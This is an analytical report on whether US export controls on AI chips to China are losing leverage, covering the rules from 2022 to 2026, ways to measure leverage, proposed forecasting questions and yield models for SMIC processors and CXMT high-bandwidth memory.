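# Leading indicators that a technology denial regime is losing its leverage

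## What the controls on AI chips restrict

A technology denial regime is a set of export controls, with the licensing and enforcement behind them, that one state or group of states uses to try to keep a technology from another state or its firms. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran one against the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. The current example is the US-led effort to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. It began in October 2022, and the US government has rewritten it every year since, sometimes tightening it and sometimes loosening it.

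A technology denial regime gives the states that run it leverage, meaning the loss the target suffers when it must use its best available alternatives instead of the denied technology. This leverage can shrink without any change in the rules, because the alternatives improve or smugglers get the technology through. It can also shrink because the controlling state decides to sell. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how AI chips are made and which chips were restricted when.

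### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. Nvidia, the Californian market leader, designs these chips. Its engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors with specialised software, nearly all of it from three suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA), and send the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan.

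TSMC builds the chip layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted parts. The projection step, called lithography, largely determines how small a transistor can be. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. A factory without them can partly make up for this by exposing a single layer several times with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its most advanced chips this way. Every extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

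Defects lower the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work to specification. About sixty chips the size of Nvidia's H100, its 2022 flagship, fit on a wafer. At a yield of 60 per cent the foundry gets 36 good chips, and at 20 per cent it gets 12, using the same machines and at nearly the same cost.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Manufacturers make it by stacking eight or more thin memory chips and running thousands of vertical connections through the stack. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce nearly all HBM. The last step is packaging, which fixes the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC also does most of this for Nvidia, and a shortage of packaging capacity in 2023 and 2024 substantially limited how many AI chips Nvidia could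 sell.

### Why a handful of firms makes denial possible

A state can deny a buyer only what the buyer cannot get elsewhere. If ten countries sold EUV machines, China could respond to a Dutch refusal by switching suppliers. But only ASML sells them, three firms sell nearly all the HBM, and one foundry makes most of the best processors. All of these firms are based in the United States or in countries that depend on it for their security. New entrants cannot change this quickly, since ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a production tool.

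The United States does not own most of these bottlenecks, so it regulates them through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the controls, describes the rule in the preamble to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Under the rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology, software or tools. The claim covers only specific combinations of product, destination, buyer and use. But every advanced foundry runs on US equipment and design software, so Washington can require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a customer in China.

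The claim works best when the other government agrees with it, and four governments matter most:

- **The Netherlands** controls the lithography step. It has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and since September 2023 it has required licences for the better DUV machines as well.
- **Japan** is home to Tokyo Electron, Nikon and other makers of equipment for coating, etching, cleaning and lithography, and to the main suppliers of light-sensitive chemicals. It added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its licensing list in July 2023.
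- **South Korea** is home to the two largest makers of HBM.
- **Taiwan** has TSMC, both for the processors and for the packaging. In June 2025 it put Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, and SMIC on its own list of firms that Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply.

The December 2024 rule shows how much Washington prefers to have its allies' consent. It extended US export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls, and not those from South Korea or Taiwan.

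Concentrated supply also gives the target a reason to develop alternatives. When BIS asked for comments on its first set of controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American firms. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the BIS chip rule of October 2023, includes the bureau's reply that it shared the concern about unilateral US controls and intended to keep them narrow. Fourteen months later, BIS cited substantial public evidence that China was responding to the equipment controls by funding research, new facilities and domestic toolmakers. These efforts marked the start of substitution, in which the target replaces the controlled product with one the controlling states cannot withhold.

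### Counting in H100-equivalents

Nvidia alone has sold more than half a dozen relevant chip models, so analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100, measured by rated processing speed. The US rules use a closely related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Dividing any chip's TPP by 15,800 converts it to H100e.

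| Nvidia chip | TPP (approx.) | H100e | Memory speed, terabytes per second | Place in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 | Under control since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.4 | Under control since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.4 | Nvidia's answer to the 2022 rule; under control since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Nvidia's answer to the 2023 rule; licence needed since April 2025 |
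| H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 | BIS presumes denial |

H100e doesn't account for memory. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing speed but faster memory. Training a model depends heavily on processing speed, while answering users' questions with a finished model often depends heavily on memory, so an H20 can be much more useful for answering questions than its rating of 0.15 H100e suggests. This error affects any total in H100e and grows with the share of H20-like chips.

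### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on its control list. BIS (2022) also added licence requirements for goods going to supercomputers and advanced chip production in China, and claimed authority over more foreign-made chips. The rule covered chips that had both a processing score of 4,800 or more and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second in exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the processing score, cut the exchange speed and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Measured in H100e, the H800 counts the same as an H100.

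BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by TPP and by TPP per unit of chip area, so that a designer could not avoid the controls by selling several small chips instead of a large one. The same rule extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, to make resale harder, and applied it to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate. A second rule issued the same day covered more chipmaking equipment. Some companies had asked for longer notice, but BIS answered that six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

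A December 2024 rule required a licence for HBM above a certain speed for its size, with compliance due by 31 December. The threshold covered every type of HBM then in production. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because the designer has BIS approval.

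Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which stopped sales. The government reversed course in July, and in August it began issuing licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators meanwhile discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the processing speed of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the change on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial, rejecting applications unless there was some unusual reason to grant them. Under the new rule, it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 (about 1.3 H100e) and a memory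 speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that US customers will face no delay and that its shipments to China will not exceed half its shipments to US customers. A US laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips over a network.

The offer covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States first. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, notes that the United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on them.

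In mid-July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and on 17 November said that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Beijing had been restricting imports to push its companies towards Chinese chips. AsiaOne also carries a Reuters figure of about 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. That figure is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips at even $20,000 each would come to $12 billion. A low count of H200s in China in 2026 partly reflects Beijing's policy, so it is weaker evidence of the strength of American controls than it seems.

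### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026 the controls applied mostly to physical chips. A Chinese company that could not import a B200 could still rent one in, say, Malaysia and use it over the network. By most estimates, this remote access accounts for a large part of the restricted computing power that Chinese firms use. Remote access and smuggling together make up leakage, the target's use of controlled technology despite the controls.

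BIS announced a rule against it in a press release dated 15 November and filed the text the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the release states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026). The text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order now requires the phrase.

Under the main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China. BIS will decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's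 analysis, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, whereas leading laboratories train their models on clusters of 100,000 or more. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among sites that it runs as one system.

The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought its chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The requirement does not cover HBM on its own. It also does not cover recommendation systems for shops and social media, which leaves an opening for companies that run both a video feed and an AI laboratory.

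The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, in which case the exporter only has to report the shipment. Foundries have fewer ways to clear a processor whose designer has ties to a restricted country. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that BIS never enforced.

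Morrison Foerster considers some of what BIS wrote about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies contestable, so a figure for "illegal" remote access before November 2026 depends on which reading of the old rules an analyst accepts. The new rule also leaves a gap because it applies to exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad.

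### What is in force in December 2026

The January 2026 policy on the H200 still stands, although Nvidia has no plans to ship under it. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of 2 December, considers the withdrawal of H200 licences as one possible scenario. BIS still reviews licence applications for faster chips, such as the B200, with a presumption of denial. The controls on HBM, chipmaking equipment and foundries still apply. The remote-access rule also applies, and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, its list of firms that suppliers need a licence to serve.

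Some of these provisions have expiry dates. Chip designers have until 31 December to apply for the approval that lets foundries treat their products as harmless, after BIS (2026) extended the deadline in April. A September 2025 rule would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would matter a great deal in a country where banned companies can quickly set up subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the pause to 10 January 2027. Congress may go further. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation and name two bills, RASA and MATCH.

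## Deciding what would count as lost leverage

Before forecasting whether the chip controls will lose their leverage, an analyst has to define what would count as losing it. American officials have given the controls several aims since 2022, and the same fact can indicate success at one and failure at another. In the CSIS paper *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that without agreed measures of success, analysts count whatever is easy to count, and their verdicts swing from praise to condemnation.

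### The aims behind the controls

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the most ambitious aim at a technology summit three weeks before the first chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also described export controls as a way to impose costs, and gave the example of Russia, which he said was using chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

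Others emphasise time. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, summed up the policy as an effort to stop or delay China's production of advanced chips, the machines that make them, AI processors and supercomputers (Wolf, 2024, *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours the controls, hopes they will raise China's costs, lengthen its timelines and buy the United States time (FDD, 2025).

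The Trump administration has added two aims that fit badly with these. The first is to make China dependent on American technology, which requires sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would keep buying American chips and get "addicted" to American technology, as Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025). The second aim is bargaining power. Lutnick said that Washington had put the H20, the weakened Nvidia chip it had blocked that April, into a trade deal that restarted Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. China's commerce ministry described the approval as Washington's own initiative, according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note from Rhodium Group, points out that Treasury Secretary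 Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

Bargaining power is a poor outcome to forecast if even the parties can't agree that a bargain took place. It also makes other measurements harder to interpret. Washington restricted chip-design software in 2025 and then withdrew the restriction during trade talks. That withdrawal may be a success for someone using controls to bargain, but it is a loss for someone trying to hold China back. The Center for a New American Security's *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) argued against mixing the two aims, saying that controls should protect a technological edge, not win concessions.

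*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for the controls. It assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, which it considers very generous. Even so, Huawei's output in computing power would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is growing faster. On these numbers, the controls are failing if their aim is to stop Chinese production, which would rise fivefold in two years, but working if their aim is the largest possible lead.

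In 2025, people who agreed that Nvidia's H20 chip was better than Huawei's chips disagreed about whether to sell it to China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the United States shouldn't sell the H20 because it was far better than anything Huawei could make. Lutnick wanted to sell it so that Chinese buyers would become dependent on it, which they would have little reason to do if it were inferior.

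The aim of the H200 rule of January 2026 is much weaker than Sullivan's. BIS wrote that its conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing would not exceed American capability or supply. An American lead of 10 per cent would meet that standard. An analyst who reports that the controls "still work" has to say by which standard and over what period. Wolf thinks that unilateral American controls almost always work in the short term but lose their effect as foreign manufacturers remove American parts, software and tools from their products.

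### Leverage as a difference

The aims other than bargaining depend, in different ways, on leverage, which is the difference between what Chinese firms could do if they could buy chips freely and what they can do with Chinese-made, licensed, smuggled and rented chips combined. The numbers below are invented, and are in thousands of H100 equivalents (H100e) that Chinese firms gain in a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if leakage grows | Year 2, if Chinese production grows |
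|---|---|---|---|
| With free purchase | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chinese-made | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Licensed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Smuggled | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Rented abroad | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Total under the controls | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| **Leverage** | **500** | **300** | **300** |
| Leverage if every foreign channel closed | 900 | 900 | 700 |

Leverage falls from 500 to 300 in both versions of the second year. The last row differs because, by closing every channel, the controlling states could still raise leverage to 900 if leakage grew, but only to 700 if Chinese production grew.

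Suppose that demand for AI doubles, so that Chinese firms would gain 2,000 if they could buy freely, while Chinese production triples as in the last column. Leverage rises to 1,300, so the loss from denial more than doubles even though Chinese output has tripled.

Smuggling reduces leverage over how many chips Chinese buyers get but leaves some leverage over what they pay. If a smuggled chip costs $45,000 and the same chip costs $30,000 where sale is legal, 100,000 smuggled chips cost Chinese buyers an extra $1.5 billion. Chinese companies also lose computing power when Beijing discourages them from buying chips that Washington has licensed. American denial doesn't cause that loss, so those chips belong in the licensed row even if nobody was allowed to buy them.

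The row for free purchase is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can observe it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China, estimated the figures needed for such a calculation in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The paper argues against sales of the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of the company's flagship. For 2026, it assumed American output of about 26 million H100 equivalents, Chinese output of about 0.6 million, and smuggling equal to 4 per cent of the American total, or about one million.

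Under a ban with smuggling, China would gain about 1.7 million H100e. If it bought 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, it would gain about 4.9 million. In IFP's extreme case, in which 45 per cent of all American AI chip revenue comes from China, it would gain about 12.4 million. Leverage in 2026, measured as the difference between the ban and each sales case, would therefore be 3.2 to 10.7 million H100e. The range depends entirely on the guess about how much Chinese firms would buy. Including rented chips would lower both ends.

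IFP reports that under a ban with no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China. With smuggling, it would gain 11.7 times as much. Even a small amount of smuggling lowers the ratio sharply because Chinese production is small. With the more modest sales, the ratio would fall to 4, which would pass the test in the H200 rule but fail Sullivan's. In the extreme case, China would gain slightly more than the United States.

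### Erosion that enforcement can reverse, and erosion that it can't

Smuggled and rented chips weaken the denial regime, but the Chinese firms using them still depend on American designs and Taiwanese factories. Domestic production ends that dependence, at least for the chips China makes itself.

Enforcement works faster on some channels than on others. A data centre can cut off a Chinese customer at once if a rule such as the one of November 2026 gives it reason to. Washington can also halt legal sales overnight by requiring a licence, as it did with the H20. Smuggling is harder to deal with because stopping new deliveries doesn't affect the chips already in Chinese data centres, which will stay useful for years. Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, thinks the United States could cut smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will, for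 instance by requiring technology that verifies a chip's location. Nobody has tested this at scale.

The best available estimate of how the two kinds of erosion compare comes from Rhodium Group's December 2026 projections. Rhodium measures the gap as computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would double the projected 2027 gap from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the gap depends mostly on how many chips China makes. With the same strict enforcement, it would be 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. These projections assume that the enforcement succeeds, but the pattern is plausible, because enforcement can change the gap a great deal in the next year or two but can do much less about factories that already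 work.

The growth of domestic factories is hard to reverse because their sales pay for improvements. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how a protected home market lets Chinese firms cut costs, fund research and justify bigger plants. Critics of the controls say denial speeds up this process. Even if Washington later offered better chips, Beijing would have little reason to let the plants close.

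A chip sold under a Chinese brand may still contain foreign parts, so the brand alone doesn't prove that the erosion is irreversible. Huawei used two little-known design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to get processors from TSMC for its Ascend AI chips, and IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC processors and Korean memory. Such chips are leakage, even if Huawei sells them as domestic products. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that US government sources put Huawei's capacity for the year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others, who counted the TSMC parts, projected 700,000 or more. SMIC still makes its own chips partly on foreign machines, which foreign engineers service, so spare parts and maintenance remain a source of some leverage.

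Leverage can also erode irreversibly outside China. In October 2020 Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, told investors that the company was looking at non-American measuring tools to sidestep US restrictions, according to CNAS. If suppliers do this widely, the United States loses its legal claim over their products and can't recover it by writing a stricter rule.

### Which indicators move first

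The indicators move in roughly the following order. A Chinese foundry first needs engineers and machines. Its engineers then tune the process, which raises the yield. Higher yield and more machines increase chip output, buyers start replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, and total computing power grows. AI laboratories use that computing power to train better models.

The early steps can take a long time. ASML sold its first commercial immersion machines, the better kind of DUV, in 2003, and TSMC first used them to produce 7-nanometre chips in 2018. IFP uses this history to argue that a Chinese prototype of an immersion machine is no immediate threat. That seems right for machines built in China, although a follower who knows that a method works can move faster than the pioneer. Imported machines shorten the wait. SMIC reached 7 nanometres in 2022 on foreign DUV machines, which Harithas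 says was well beyond what experts had thought possible. The United States also began its current campaign with machines, when it started pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to hold back EUV. Without that pressure, China would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*.

Model performance comes last and is the easiest to misread. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. Some observers concluded from the release that the controls had failed, but R1 was no evidence about Chinese chipmaking. It did show that a laboratory could get more out of limited computing power than many had expected.

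Smuggling and rental fall outside this sequence. They add to computing power directly, within months, and a new rule can change them just as quickly. If total computing power jumps while yield and output stay flat, an analyst should suspect leakage.

An indicator from early in the sequence gives more warning, but progress can still stall at any later step. For example, a machine may never reach a usable yield, or a working chip may find no buyers.

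### Four tests for an indicator

Lead time starts when an analyst can read the indicator, which may be later than the underlying event, and ends when the outcome arrives. Harithas expects the United States to learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late. If yield improves two years before the output matters, and the news takes eighteen months to get out, analysts have six months of warning.

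A given change in an indicator should also always mean the same thing for leverage. H200 sales in China fail this test because a drop can reflect either US limits or the Chinese government's confidence in Chinese chips.

The third requirement is that an indicator give few false alarms. A false alarm signals lost leverage when the leverage in fact lasted, so an analyst can count them only in regimes whose outcome is known. The reaction to DeepSeek is a possible false alarm, because Rhodium Group still thought in July 2025 that it was premature to declare the chip controls a failure. An analyst can always reduce false alarms by waiting for a larger movement, but this shortens the lead time.

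The last test is whether a figure resists manipulation by whoever publishes it. Harithas expects China to keep its yields secret and to announce misleading targets, and he suspects that the national goal of 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025 was one of these. Beijing has a reason to exaggerate Huawei's progress if Washington sells better chips whenever Huawei improves, a policy Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", and a reason to hide that progress if Washington responds by tightening the controls. Among American publishers, Nvidia benefits when Huawei looks strong, since that supports the case for selling, and organisations that favour the controls benefit when it looks weak. There is no neutral official measure to use instead, and Wolf told Congress's commission in 2024 that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

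### Three questions to forecast

A question about leverage itself could never be resolved, because nobody can observe what the target would buy if it could buy freely. The questions here therefore use observable quantities. The answer to each is the median of the estimates that at least three independent organisations publish by 30 June of the following year. If fewer than three do, the question is void, except where noted. The thresholds are judgement calls, and they are useful mainly because they are fixed in advance.

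1. **On 31 December 2027, will the computing power installed in the United States be less than five times the total available to Chinese firms, with Chinese-made, licensed, smuggled and rented chips all included?** Rhodium Group's projections for 2027 run from 6 times upwards, so a yes would mean a faster loss than it expects on any path. A yes could also come from Washington selling more chips or American companies building less, and the forecaster should record which.

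2. **In 2028, will chips with both processor and high-bandwidth memory made in China supply at least half of the computing power that Chinese firms add that year, at home and abroad, and equal at least a tenth of what the United States adds?** This question is about irreversible erosion, and chips with TSMC processors or Korean memory don't count towards a yes. The second condition is there because Beijing could otherwise meet the first simply by banning imports.

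3. **On 31 December 2028, will any Chinese company run a computing cluster at least half as powerful as the largest American one, counting linked sites that work as one system?** Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips to keep up, and that China could already match the 100,000-chip clusters that were the largest when he wrote. Satellite images, power records and company statements can settle this one without three estimates. If no public evidence of such a cluster exists by 30 June 2029, the answer is no. That rule favours a no, since Harithas also warns that China could hide a large cluster inside an aluminium smelter's power use. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately how likely the cluster is to exist and how likely outsiders are to find it.

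## Measuring domestic production: yield, wafers and memory

Two companies will largely determine whether Chinese-made chips can supply half of the computing power that Chinese firms add in 2028. SMIC makes the processors, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to make HBM. Neither publishes its yields on these products, so analysts rely on leaks, teardowns and models. The same leaked yield can come from a good factory or a bad one, depending on the size of the chip and what the source counted, though news reports often treat it as a measure of progress.

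### From a yield figure to computing power

A foundry prints many copies of a processor on each wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces, called dies. Huawei's recent AI chips contain two processor dies each. The computing power that a foundry can contribute is therefore

wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × performance per chip

The number of processors made is an upper limit on chip production, because each chip also needs memory and packaging, and the scarcest input limits the total. If SMIC can make processors for two million chips but Huawei can find memory for only one million, Huawei can make only one million chips.

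Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a single one can ruin a die, so a large die is likelier to fail than a small one. The simplest formula for this, the Poisson model, is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the defect density, meaning the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

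According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to raise the yield, since TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The table assumes 0.3 defects per square centimetre for both chips.

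| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area, mm² | 665 | 400 |
| Dies per wafer, allowing for waste at the edge | 80 | 143 |
| Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | 14% | 30% |
| Working dies per wafer | 11 | 43 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| H100e per chip (approx.) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H100e per wafer | 4 | 11 |

The yield more than doubles in this example although the process is no better. The smaller die does raise output, so Huawei's redesign reduces American leverage. But Huawei can't repeat the gain many times, and the higher yield isn't evidence that SMIC has learned to make fewer defects. An analyst can check for that by converting each yield Y and die area A into a defect density, D = −ln(Y) ÷ A. Yields of 14 per cent on the old die and 30 per cent on the new die both give 0.3. If SMIC had reached 30 per cent on the old die, its defect density would have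 fallen to about 0.18.

Defects tend to cluster, so the Poisson formula underestimates the yield of large dies. A common alternative that allows for moderate clustering gives about 22 per cent for the larger die and 36 per cent for the smaller one. Designers also switch off faulty sections of a die and sell the rest as a working chip, so two companies with identical factories can report different yields.

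### SMIC's yield and capacity

There is little public evidence on SMIC's defect density. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, describe the yields of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes as poor. They attribute this to the immaturity of the processes, the export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. Epoch calculates that if SMIC gets a 70 per cent yield on a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor, the same defect density would give 12 per cent on an 800-square-millimetre die. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, close to the 0.3 in the table, but the 70 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement.

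Capacity is easier to estimate because analysts can track factories and machines. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and consider these figures conservative. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Even if SMIC made every die, these chips would take about 11,000 wafers a month at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, or 18 per cent of its 2026 capacity. At 0.5 defects, they would take about 34,000, or more than half. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, so at the higher defect density it could run out of wafers before Huawei ran out of memory.

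Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited wafer output a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than any weakness in Chinese chip design. They compare wafers with design skill, not with memory, so they could be right about smaller designers even if memory is the main limit on Huawei. Patel and colleagues also expect more wafers from outside SMIC, because Huawei is building its own factories.

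SMIC's financial results are a poor substitute for data on its advanced processes. The company used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), but that rate covers the whole company, including older processes. Revenue then reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, cites industry observers who conclude that China's shift to domestic chips has become irreversible. Yet the co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the better-than-expected revenue to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which AI data centres use but which can be made without a 7-nanometre process.

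Teardowns are better evidence about performance per chip. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on its newest process, N+3. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that the chip's finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than on Intel's most advanced process, but that its transistor density is 38 per cent lower than Intel's. Epoch calculates that N+3 has about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its next generation of chips. A teardown can show what SMIC is able to print, but not how many dies it discards for each good one.

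Huawei plans to make up for the lower density by stacking one processor die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors in 2026 and expects to use the technique in Ascend chips in 2030. The yield formula explains why phones come first. With Epoch's assumed 70 per cent yield on a phone-sized die, about half of two-die stacks would work. With 800-square-millimetre dies and the same defect density, only about 1 per cent would, before any losses from bonding.

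### Why losses multiply in stacked memory

Yield losses compound in the same way in HBM, but over more layers. If each layer succeeds with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability yⁿ.

The most recent yield figures for CXMT come from a Reuters report of 28 October 2026, which Popa (2026) summarises in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Two people familiar with the matter said that 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E, the generation of memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, worked, against around 70 per cent at the market leader, SK Hynix. If all the losses came from stacking 12 layers, CXMT would be succeeding on roughly 87 to 90 per cent of layers and SK Hynix on 97 per cent, so a difference of 7 to 10 points per layer would compound to 40 to 50 points in the finished stacks.

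But a manufacturer also loses dies before it stacks them. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report from June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. They assume that 35 per cent of the memory dies pass testing on the wafer and 70 per cent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. If the 35 per cent also held for a 12-layer HBM3E stack, and Reuters' figure covered both stages, CXMT would be stacking 95 to 99 per cent of layers successfully. That would be about as good as SK Hynix, and most of the gap between them would come from making the dies.

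The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Export controls don't cover the bonding machines for HBM (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*), so CXMT could fix stacking problems with practice. Wang and colleagues suspect that losses on the wafer partly reflect limits on equipment, so those losses may last longer. They call stacking CXMT's major obstacle, but in their model the company loses far more dies on the wafer. An analyst who learns that CXMT's yield has risen should therefore find out which stage improved.

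Yield also depends on the number of layers. In this model, going from 8 layers to 12 with no change in CXMT's process would lower the overall yield from about 25 to about 20 per cent. Nvidia's suppliers are moving to taller stacks, so CXMT's process could be improving even if its yield stays flat.

### Is CXMT in volume production?

In late November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that CXMT expected to begin limited HBM3E production within two months, so the company has until the end of December to meet its own timetable. Limited production would still fall well short of what Huawei needs.

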